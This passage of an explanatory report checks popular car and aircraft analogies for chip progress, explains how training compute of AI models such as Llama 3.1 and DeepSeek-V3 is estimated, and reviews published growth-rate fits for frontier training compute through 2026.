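The three factors can't all describe the same thing, though. The 4004 drew about a watt. A chip that did 3,500 times the work at 90,000 times the efficiency would need only about 40 milliwatts, but Intel rated common laptop versions of the Core i5 at 15 watts. The 4004 also cost about $60 at launch, and a 60,000th of that is a tenth of a cent, far less than anyone paid for a Core i5. The energy and cost factors probably refer to a single transistor. If so, the four-cent Beetle comparison applies the fall in the price of a component to the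 price of a whole car.

The performance factor looks like a ratio of clock speeds. The 4004 ran at about 740,000 ticks per second, and 3,500 times that is about 2.6 billion, or 2.6 GHz, a typical speed for a Core i5 of the time. If so, the factor leaves out the newer chip's gains from doing more in each tick.

Some reports added errors. CIO's *Gordon Moore is still amazed at how Moore's Law shaped the tech industry* gives the factor of 60,000 as growth in clock speed, which would put the Core i5 at 44 GHz. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations* gives the period as 34 years instead of 44, which would raise annual performance growth from 20 to 27 percent.

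### The Economist's car

In March 2016 The Economist opened an editorial on the end of predictable hardware progress by comparing chips with cars and buildings. Intel's 4004 had 2,300 transistors, while its Skylake of 2015 had about 1.75 billion and "about 400,000 times as much computing muscle". According to the editorial, if cars and buildings had improved at such rates since 1971, by 2016 the fastest car would have reached a tenth of the speed of light, up from the Ferrari Daytona's 280 km/h, and the tallest building would have stretched half way to the Moon, up from 415 metres. Goldstein Report's *The future of computing* reprints the passage.

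Three measures could lie behind the car's speed:

- The number of transistors rose about 760,000-fold, which would take the Ferrari to 20 percent of the speed of light.
- Clock speed rose about 5,400-fold, if the Skylake chip ran at 4 GHz. That gives 0.14 percent.
- A factor of 400,000 gives 112 million km/h, or 10.4 percent.

The Economist therefore used its "computing muscle" figure of 400,000. The building comparison confirms this, since 415 metres times 400,000 is 166,000 kilometres, or 43 percent of the distance to the Moon. But the passage cites no test for the 400,000, which is more than 100 times Intel's own figure for a chip only one generation older. Intel's figure may be too low, for the reason above. The Economist's could be about right for a program that uses all of a chip's cores and its full word length, but we have no way to check it.

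The Economist's own journalists also used other numbers. In *Double, double, toil and trouble*, a survey The Economist published the same month, Cross calls modern computers 100,000 times more powerful than the huge computers of the 4004's day. Cross also writes that 22 doublings make a factor of 4 million, and that this is what happened. The example is an Intel server chip with over 5 billion transistors, but that is about 2.2 million times as many as the 4004 had, or 21 doublings. The comparison is also generous because it sets a server chip against a chip designed for a calculator.

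The following January, Cross wrote in The Guardian, as quoted in NextDraft's *Moore, Moore, Moore*, that the 1971 car would have reached 420 million miles per hour by 2015, about two-thirds of the speed of light. That figure is almost exactly 100 miles per hour doubled 22 times, so it appears to come from Moore's law itself, with a doubling every two years, rather than from measurements of a chip. Cross added that cars twice as fast, which would exceed the speed of light, would begin to arrive before the end of 2017.

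The table puts the recovered rates side by side. Those for the Rolls-Royce and the 767's price use the starting values assumed above.

| Analogy | Factor | Years | Ordinary rate | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce (1978), price | 20,000 | 30 | 39% | 33% |
| Rolls-Royce (1978), fuel | 200,000 | 30 | 50% | 41% |
| Boeing 767 (1982), speed | 136 | 25 | 22% | 20% |
| Boeing 767 (1982), price | 80,000 | 25 | 57% | 45% |
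| Beetle (2015), speed | 3,500 | 44 | 20% | 19% |
| Beetle (2015), fuel | 90,000 | 44 | 30% | 26% |
| Beetle (2015), price | 60,000 | 44 | 28% | 25% |
| The Economist's Ferrari (2016), speed | 400,000 | 44 | 34% | 29% |
| Cross's car (2017), speed | 4.2 million | 44 | 41% | 35% |

The comparisons for the last two cars and the Beetle all cover 1971 to 2015, yet their speed factors differ by up to 1,200 times.

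### Building one properly

A sound comparison with cars or aircraft needs a measured growth factor for computing, which can be calculated from Nordhaus's medians. The median machine's computing power rose from 118,000 times that of hand calculation in the 1950s to 839 billion times in 2000–2006, a factor of 7.1 million. Over the roughly 48 years between the two samples, that is a logarithmic growth rate of 33 percent a year.

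The Boeing 707 flew at 885 km/h in 1958, in the same decade as the first sample. Multiplying that speed by 7.1 million gives 6.3 billion km/h, nearly six times the speed of light.

A Boeing 707 that had sped up as much as computers did would fly faster than light, which is impossible. Computers could improve that much because their speed is measured in operations finished per second, including those done at the same time. The median clock speed in Nordhaus's data rose only 10,000-fold over the same period, which would take the 707 to less than 1 percent of the speed of light. The remaining factor of about 700 came mostly from doing more work per clock cycle. An airline can similarly carry more passengers by flying more aircraft at once, but each passenger still takes just as long to cross the Atlantic.

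Converting the factor into time is more natural. An eight-hour flight would take four milliseconds, just as a calculation that took a 1950s computer eight hours would take the later machine four milliseconds.

The median cost of a calculation in Nordhaus's data fell by a factor of 5.6 billion between the two samples. A $500 airfare that fell by the same factor would be about nine millionths of a cent. The price factor is almost 800 times the speed factor, although both describe the same machines over the same years.

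The comparison also works in reverse. Airliners have become only a few percent faster since the 707. If computers had improved as little, the median machine of the early 2000s would have been about 120,000 times as fast as a person calculating with a pencil, instead of 839 billion times as fast.

### What the analogies leave out

Analogies help convey size, since few people can picture a factor of 7 million but most know how long a flight takes. They are much less useful as evidence about technology. In Siemens' *Moore’s Law, the auto industry and the need for a new innovation yardstick*, Andrew Macleod objected that The Economist's version compares apples to oranges.

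Most of these comparisons mix attributes. They may apply the price of one transistor, the energy efficiency of another and the clock speed of a whole chip to the same car. Transistor count is a particularly poor measure of speed, because a chip can use extra transistors for memory or for cores that a given program leaves idle. Krzanich himself joked, as quoted in The Daily Astorian's *Moore's law turns 50*, that the 300,000-mph Beetle would still be stuck in traffic on Highway 101. A fast processor is similarly held up when it has to wait for data from memory.

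In some comparisons, the car's speed doesn't match the stated improvement in computing. New Humanist's *Why you might not want the most powerful computer imaginable* applies a 100-million-fold gain since 1965 to cars and concludes that they would travel at close to the speed of light. But with that gain, a car that did 70 miles per hour in 1965 would now travel at about ten times the speed of light.

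The comparisons also leave out what people want from a car besides speed and economy. Gordon Moore used to tell a version in talks, and a listener once pointed out that the car would be only two inches long. The jokes about exploding and crashing cars are a similar objection, about reliability. A car that fails can kill its passengers, whereas software can fail often and still sell, and carmakers have put much of their effort into safety. US road deaths fell from 5.04 per 100 million miles driven in 1969 to 1.18 in 2016, according to Econlib's *Are cars much better than 50 years ago*. None of the analogies includes this improvement of 3 percent a year.

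A past growth factor also doesn't show whether the growth will continue. The Economist used its Ferrari comparison to introduce an article about the growth coming to an end, but the comparison would have been the same in an article that predicted another fifty years of growth.

### Making or judging an analogy

1. Find the two machines, or samples of machines, and the years between them. If the analogy names neither, there is nothing to check.
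2. Recover the factor and the annual rate, and compare them with the record for that period. Nordhaus's average of 45 percent a year is for computation per dollar and is the wrong yardstick for clock speed.
3. Match like with like: the time a calculation takes with the time of a trip, the cost of a calculation with a fare, and calculations per joule with miles per gallon.
4. Keep speed and price apart. Computation per dollar already includes the gain in speed, so multiplying the two factors counts it twice.
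5. Try another reasonable measure. If the answer changes a hundredfold, as it does between Intel's figure and The Economist's, quote the range.

Analogies about chips are especially misleading when applied to AI training compute, which is a total amount of computation rather than a speed. The equivalent for cars is the total distance a fleet covers. Ten times as many 1971 Beetles, each driven for three times as long, would cover thirty times the distance with no improvement in the car, and the fuel bill would also be thirty times as high.

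At five times a year, training compute grows about 3,100-fold in five years. Over the same period, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips grows about sevenfold at the recent rate of 49 percent a year. The growth in training compute therefore came largely from buying more chips and running them for longer, so the comparison "if cars had improved like AI training" overstates how much the engineering improved.

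## Estimating how much computation a training run used

The two standard ways to estimate training compute are to count the operations in the model or to multiply the chips' running time by their speed. OpenAI used both methods in a 2018 analysis of training compute, and Epoch AI uses them for its database.

It is hard to measure a training run's total computation directly. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes trials of several profilers, programs that record what a chip does. They tended to overcount or undercount operations, and ignored some kinds entirely.

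### Counting the operations

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token:

- In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. Each parameter multiplies one number, and the result goes into a sum, which makes two operations.
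- In the backward pass, the computer works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about two more.
- The backward pass also has to work out how much each layer's inputs contributed, so that it can continue to the layer before. This takes another two.

Updating the parameters adds little computation, because developers usually do it only once per large batch of examples. If they go through the data several times, each token counts once per pass.

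Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B:

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total, but that is weak confirmation because it probably used the same formula.

A benchmark guide from NVIDIA provides a better check of the formula. It gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training this model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, while the formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. Attention multiplies intermediate results together, and a count based on parameters misses these multiplications.

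Attention adds roughly 12 × layers × width × sequence length operations per token, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. With Llama's 126 layers and width of 16,384, this adds about 8 percent to the formula's estimate for sequences of 8,192 tokens. It would add 134 percent at 131,072 tokens, the longest text the model accepts. Meta did the main part of the training on the shorter sequences, so the formula works well here.

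### Counting the hardware

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The model card on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Meta's most efficient set-up reached about 40 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak, which gives:

30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

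This is 16 percent more than the first method gives. The two estimates would agree if average utilisation over all the chip-hours had been about 35 percent. That figure is plausible because a rate from the most efficient set-up is likely to be above the average, and a large cluster loses time whenever something breaks.

It is easy to get a much worse estimate from the same sources. The model card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours, but this covers three models, and using it raises the estimate to 5.6 × 10²⁵. Using the H100's peak speed for sparse data doubles the original estimate to 8.8 × 10²⁵.

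When Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, were both about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation is usually a guess. It considers 30 to 50 percent utilisation typical of large runs, but its guide also cites 25 percent for GPT-3 and 56.5 percent for a Google model. Someone who assumed 50 percent for GPT-3 would overestimate its training computation by a factor of two.

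### Models that use only part of themselves

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They divide much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 14.8 trillion training tokens:

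6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for DeepSeek-V3. Using the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would make the run look larger than Llama 3.1 405B's. The error would be even larger for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the formula to 15 open models, correctly uses the 13 billion.

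Low-precision training also complicates the hardware method, as in the case of DeepSeek-V3. Its main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in the number formats used for training. Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed.

| Method | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
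| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours at 40% of the 16-bit peak | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours at 40% of the 8-bit peak | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |

A typical utilisation rate from 16-bit training doesn't carry over to 8-bit training. The chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, which is 35 percent of their 16-bit peak but only 17 percent of their 8-bit peak. Estimating the training compute from the 8-bit peak and a typical 16-bit utilisation rate therefore gives more than twice the total found by counting operations.

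For smaller projects, the number format is often unknown. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one GPU, but did not report the format. Epoch AI notes that uncertainty about the format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Its database counts operations in all formats equally, so 10²⁴ FLOP in 8 bits and in 32 bits appear as the same amount of training, although the 8-bit training costs much less.

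### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Both methods were designed for training on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is 2 + 6 = 8 operations per active parameter for each token used in training. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, the model generates four tokens for each one used in training, and the total is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14.

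An outsider rarely knows how many attempts the model wrote or how many the developer kept. Chip-hours aren't enough to work out the computation either, because chips usually run well below their normal training utilisation while a model writes text.

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, added little to the computation used for most models up to 2024. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2 percent. A month later DeepSeek released R1, built from the same base model with much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 including the base model, about 18 percent more than for V3. This comparison covers only one pair of models from early 2025, and the share may be very different in later ones.

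When a model trains on synthetic data, an estimate of its training compute may or may not include the computation used to generate that data. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned some of its reasoning from text written by an R1-series model. The formula includes V3's training on that text but not the computation used to write it, which can be large. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B takes 2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 7.2 × 10²³ needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The formula can therefore greatly understate the total computation used to produce a small model trained on such text.

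### Experiments and borrowed models

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this excluded earlier research and trial runs. Epoch AI also leaves trial runs out of training compute, partly because developers seldom report them.

The line between an experiment and the final run isn't always clear. In 2016 Google researchers used a program to search for a good image-recognition network design by training 12,800 small networks. By OpenAI's figures, each took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of about 1.9 × 10²¹. Epoch AI's table lists 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for this system, so it counts the search. That seems reasonable, since the search method was what the researchers had invented, but counting only the winning network would give a number more than 10,000 times smaller.

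Epoch AI's estimate for a model also includes the compute used to train any existing model it builds on. Google's PaLM and two later versions, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, therefore all appear in the table at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google did most of that computation only once, so adding up the three entries would overcount it.

### Early systems

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, developed in the late 1950s, learned to sort simple images by adjusting a set of weights, the equivalent of today's parameters. In one version, electric motors turned dials to change the weights, so the machine did no floating-point arithmetic. Anyone estimating its training compute has to count the operations a digital computer would have needed for the same job.

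The factor of 6 is also too high for a perceptron. A perceptron has only one layer of adjustable weights, so there is no earlier layer to pass the error back to, and it changes the weights only after a mistake. Suppose a perceptron with 1,000 weights trains on 100 images ten times. Computing its answers takes two operations per weight for each image, or 2 million operations. Correcting the weights takes up to 2 million more, depending on how often the perceptron is wrong.

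The hardware method still gives a rough answer when only the running time is known. An IBM 704, at Knight's scientific rating of 10,670 operations per second, performs about 19 million operations in half an hour. If 18 percent of those were floating-point operations, as in Knight's sample of scientific programs, the run used about 3.5 million of them.

OpenAI rebuilt old systems in software where it could and counted their operations automatically. It aimed for its estimates to be within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, but only within a factor of ten for those from 1959 to 2012. For old systems that worked with whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead of FLOP.

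### When the developer says little

Estimators can fill in some missing details with a standard method. When a paper doesn't name the GPU used, for example, Epoch AI's method is to use the average peak speed of the GPUs in other papers from that year. Estimators have to guess other details, and a guess can stay in use for years. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI knew the training time of a research version (96 GPUs for nine days) but not of the production version, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times. That implies 10 to 100 times as much compute, so OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32. OpenAI's inputs give 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, exactly the number in Epoch AI's table, so the table apparently still relies on that guess.

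Developers of closed models may say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains. Epoch AI then relies on leaks, on what it knows about the developer's chips, or on the model's test scores. The method based on test scores works like this:

1. Collect models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
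3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Combine the results with any other evidence, such as the number of chips the developer had.

Estimates based on benchmark scores can be too high because better training methods also raise scores. If a developer needs only a third of the usual compute to reach a given score, the estimate will be three times the true figure. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curves that relate scores to compute to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

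Epoch AI labels each record by its uncertainty, with 90 percent probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4, estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is Speculative. Taken literally, this means its compute could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is from less than DeepSeek-V3 to more than any model in the table. The compute estimate may be more accurate than that, because the label describes whichever is least certain of the compute, the number of parameters and the size of the training data.

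Even an estimate with the best label can be too uncertain to show whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. The EU AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but if that is an overestimate by a factor of three, the true figure is below the threshold.

### The largest known run

Epoch AI's table of notable models runs to September 2025. These are its highest estimates for several developers of closed models:

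| Developer | Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The table has no estimate for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although all three came out before its last entry. Epoch AI doesn't have enough information to estimate their compute. Slow updating is probably not the reason, since Epoch AI says it generally adds major models within two weeks.

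In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a record that was then 14 months old. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the highest estimate to date from Epoch AI's database, with a latest observation of August 2026. This running maximum stays level in any month without a new record, so the chart's recent date doesn't mean that there is recent data on the largest runs.

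Some developer has quite likely trained a larger model than Grok 4 since July 2025, but nobody outside the companies can say how much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a site of that size could do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

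## Fitting a trend to training compute, 1950s to 2026

Since 2018, researchers have published growth rates for training compute that range from about 2 to 11 times a year, often for overlapping periods. Most of the spread comes from which models they counted and when they allowed the growth rate to change.

The method is nearly always the same. Each model is plotted as a point, with publication date on the horizontal axis and the base-10 logarithm of training compute on the vertical axis. A regression then finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, and the slope of that line gives the growth rate.

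The points scatter widely around any such line. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, the language models PermuteFormer and HyperCLOVA came out four days apart in September 2021. PermuteFormer used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and HyperCLOVA used 2.0 × 10²³, about 70,000 times as much. Growth at 4× a year would take eight years to produce that difference.

### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months and the growth at roughly a factor of 10 a year. The doubling time is consistent with the 300,000-fold increase, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months. More precisely, doubling every 3.4 months is growth of 11.5× a year.

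The estimate of 300,000-fold growth in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero depends heavily on the figure used for AlphaGo Zero. If AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 300,000-fold growth means AlphaGo Zero took 1.4 × 10²³. Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero, about 200 times less, with no explanation for the difference. With that figure, compute grew only 1,400-fold between the two systems, or 4.2× a year.

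Google's translation system of September 2016, like AlphaGo Zero, points to fast growth in those years. It used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is growth of 11× a year. But that estimate is also uncertain, because it includes OpenAI's guess about the production version.

OpenAI later added older systems, starting with the perceptron in 1959, and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The booms and busts in AI funding over that half-century hardly show in the data.

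### Three eras and a disputed line

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend. They generally included a system only if it advanced the state of the art and met a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. To get confidence intervals, they refitted the trend line 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2.

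Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 17 to 29 months. The paper also gives this doubling time as 20 months in its abstract and 18 in its conclusion. The three values correspond to growth of 48, 52 and 59 percent a year, and 19 systems over 58 years are too few to distinguish between them.

From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled every 5.6 months, growing 4.4× a year. It did not visibly jump at the start of this second era, and starting the era in 2012, the year of AlexNet, gives almost the same result. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs by then.

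Their data also reproduce OpenAI's result. Between AlexNet and December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months. From then until February 2022, it doubled every 4.5 months. A fit to both periods together gives 5.7 months, slower than either, because the first trend line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹, so a single line through all the points has to be flatter than both. With this much scatter, a fit to a few years can easily be too steep, and OpenAI's covered only about five.

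The third era is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues thought that a separate class of large-scale models had appeared in late 2015, beginning with the first AlphaGo, and that its training compute doubled only every 9.9 months, or 2.3× a year. They first chose these models by eye, then found that roughly the same ones had training compute at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of their time, on a logarithmic scale. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.54 changed the doubling time only slightly, to 10.7 and 11.6 months in a closely related fit.

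One argument for a separate class of models is that some companies had clearly stopped following the ordinary budget trend. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of GPT-3, three years later, at $4.6 million. Another argument is that a single steep trend line failed to predict the growth in compute after 2017. In 2021, Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and argued that growth had stalled.

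The second argument now looks weaker. Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero implies that GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much training compute, which is growth of more than 10× a year. So the evidence for a stall depended largely on one estimate that may have been 200 times too high. Sevilla and colleagues said at the time that they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular models. They fitted the large-scale trend to 16 models, and the interval for its doubling time runs from 8 to 17 months.

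### Which models count, and where the line may bend

The dataset behind that paper became Epoch AI's database. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates and found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024. Growth was 5.3× a year for frontier models, which it defined as those among the ten largest at their release.

The two rates differ because many notable models are small. A model trained on one GPU can be described in a paper with a thousand citations, and such models lower the average. If both rates are right, the gap between the frontier line and the line for all notable models widened about 36-fold in 14 years. The choice of ten as the cut-off matters much less, since Epoch AI found similar growth with cut-offs from 1 to 20. An earlier edition of its database page used the top five in its definition.

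Epoch AI also asked whether one straight line was the right shape for the frontier. It compared this line with two alternatives:

- a kink, where the growth rate changes at some date but the line stays connected;
- a jump, where the level can also shift at that date.

A more flexible line always fits at least as well, so Epoch AI compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra adjustable number (lower scores are better). With two of the AlphaGo systems excluded, the straight line scored 222, the kink 202 and the jump 203. This is strong evidence that the growth rate changed, probably around 2018, but almost no evidence about whether the level also shifted. Epoch AI prefers the kink's estimate of 4.2× growth a year after 2018 to the jump's estimate of 4.8×.

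Epoch AI left two systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its fit. Its estimates at the time put their training compute far above that of any other system from 2017. Including them makes a trend line with a kink rise steeply to reach them and slowly afterwards, so growth after 2018 drops to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI excluded them because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which was unusual at the time. That reason is weaker now that language models also generate much of their own training data in reinforcement learning. But at the current estimate of its compute, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model in the table when it came out, so including it would probably matter much less today.

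Training compute grew fastest for language models, at 9.5× a year from June 2017 to May 2024. GPT-1, from June 2018, used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest image-recognition model in the table at that time used nearly 500 times as much. By May 2020, GPT-3 was the largest model of any kind. At about that time, growth for the ten largest language models slowed to 5.0× a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.1 to 7.3. The 9.5× rate is a poor basis for a forecast because language models could grow faster than the frontier only until they caught up with it.

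| Study and models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| OpenAI, well-known large systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
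| Epoch AI, ten largest at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| The same, after the kink, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| The same, after the kink, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI, language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, ten largest language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

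The confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from these choices. Epoch AI's interval for the ten largest models is 4.9× to 5.7× a year with one straight line, and 3.6× to 4.9× a year after the kink. Each interval accounts for scatter around the fitted line, but not for the possibility that the line has the wrong shape. Growth of 3.3× a year compounds to about 390× over five years, and 5.3× a year compounds to about 4,200×.

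Epoch AI's summary of a later fit to 428 notable models puts growth in training compute at 4.4× a year, but the results table gives 4.7×, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. When quoting a rate from this literature, it is best to use the results table and name the models and period covered.

### A projection from GPT-3

To check its rates, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and asked how large the biggest later models should have been. GPT-4 came out 2.8 years later, so growth of 4× a year predicts:

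3 × 10²³ × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table adds the same calculation for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI also used in its check, and for two later record-setting models, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Years after GPT-3 | Predicted at 4× | Predicted at 5× | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 3.5 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
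| Grok 3 | 4.7 | 21 | 60 | 35 |
| Grok 4 | 5.1 | 36 | 113 | 50 |

All four estimates lie between the two predictions. At 9.5× a year, the prediction for Gemini Ultra would have been about 17 times too high.

This test is weaker than it seems for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, because Epoch AI had already used both models to fit the rates. Epoch AI therefore repeated the exercise with data from before GPT-3's release, which gave trends of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for frontier models. Extrapolating at these rates gives a range of 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is inside that range, but a forecaster in 2020 would naturally have used the frontier rate to predict the largest model's compute, and would have overshot more than fivefold.

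Grok 3 and Grok 4 are a fairer test of the trend because they came out after Epoch AI published its growth rates. The training compute of both models fits growth of 4 to 5× a year. However, both come from a single company, and the estimates for GPT-4 and other closed models are so uncertain that a match within a factor of two is partly luck.

### Training compute and the hardware record

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the same pace as computing in general. It doubled every 21.3 months, which is a logarithmic rate of 39 percent a year, with an interval of 28 to 49 percent. Nordhaus's figure for computing per dollar, 45 percent, falls within that interval. Computing per dollar is a better comparison than Moore's law, which Sevilla and colleagues use, because it determines what a fixed budget can buy. A researcher whose budget only kept up with inflation could have stayed on the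 pre-2010 trend by replacing old computers with new ones.

After 2010, training compute grew at a logarithmic rate of about 149 percent a year. Growth in computing per dollar did not speed up to match, with estimates for AI chips ranging from 26 to 40 percent a year on the same scale.

Sevilla and colleagues' line for all models starts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2010. If it had kept rising at Nordhaus's long-run rate, a typical notable model in mid-2025 would have used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly twice as much as AlexNet. At 4.4× a year, the line reaches about 10²⁵ FLOP. More computing per dollar therefore accounts for at most three of the ten orders of magnitude, and most of the rest had to come from larger budgets.

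### Whether compute still grows fivefold a year

According to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. This is an average over about six years, so growth in the last year could differ from it.

Recent data are sparse. Epoch AI's table of notable models runs to September 2025, but only two models released after February 2025 were among the ten largest at their release, Grok 4 and a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. The fifth-largest model in the table is still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023.

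The dashboard's own numbers are also weak evidence of missing data. Its figure for growth since 2020 is roughly 10,000-fold, which takes only 5.7 years at 5× a year. Growth at that rate until November 2026 would have multiplied compute by 30,000 if it began in mid-2020, or by 60,000 if it began in January 2020. The evidence is weak because 10,000 is a round number, but the lower figure would make sense if the data ended in late 2025 or early 2026.

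In late September 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing at 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. If nobody has trained anything larger than Grok 4, average growth since GPT-3 has fallen to 3.2× a year.

But Gemini Ultra also held the record for more than 14 months, until Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. Grok 3 used seven times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which works out to almost exactly 5× a year. Because the record rises in jumps, 14 months without a new one is weak evidence of a slowdown.

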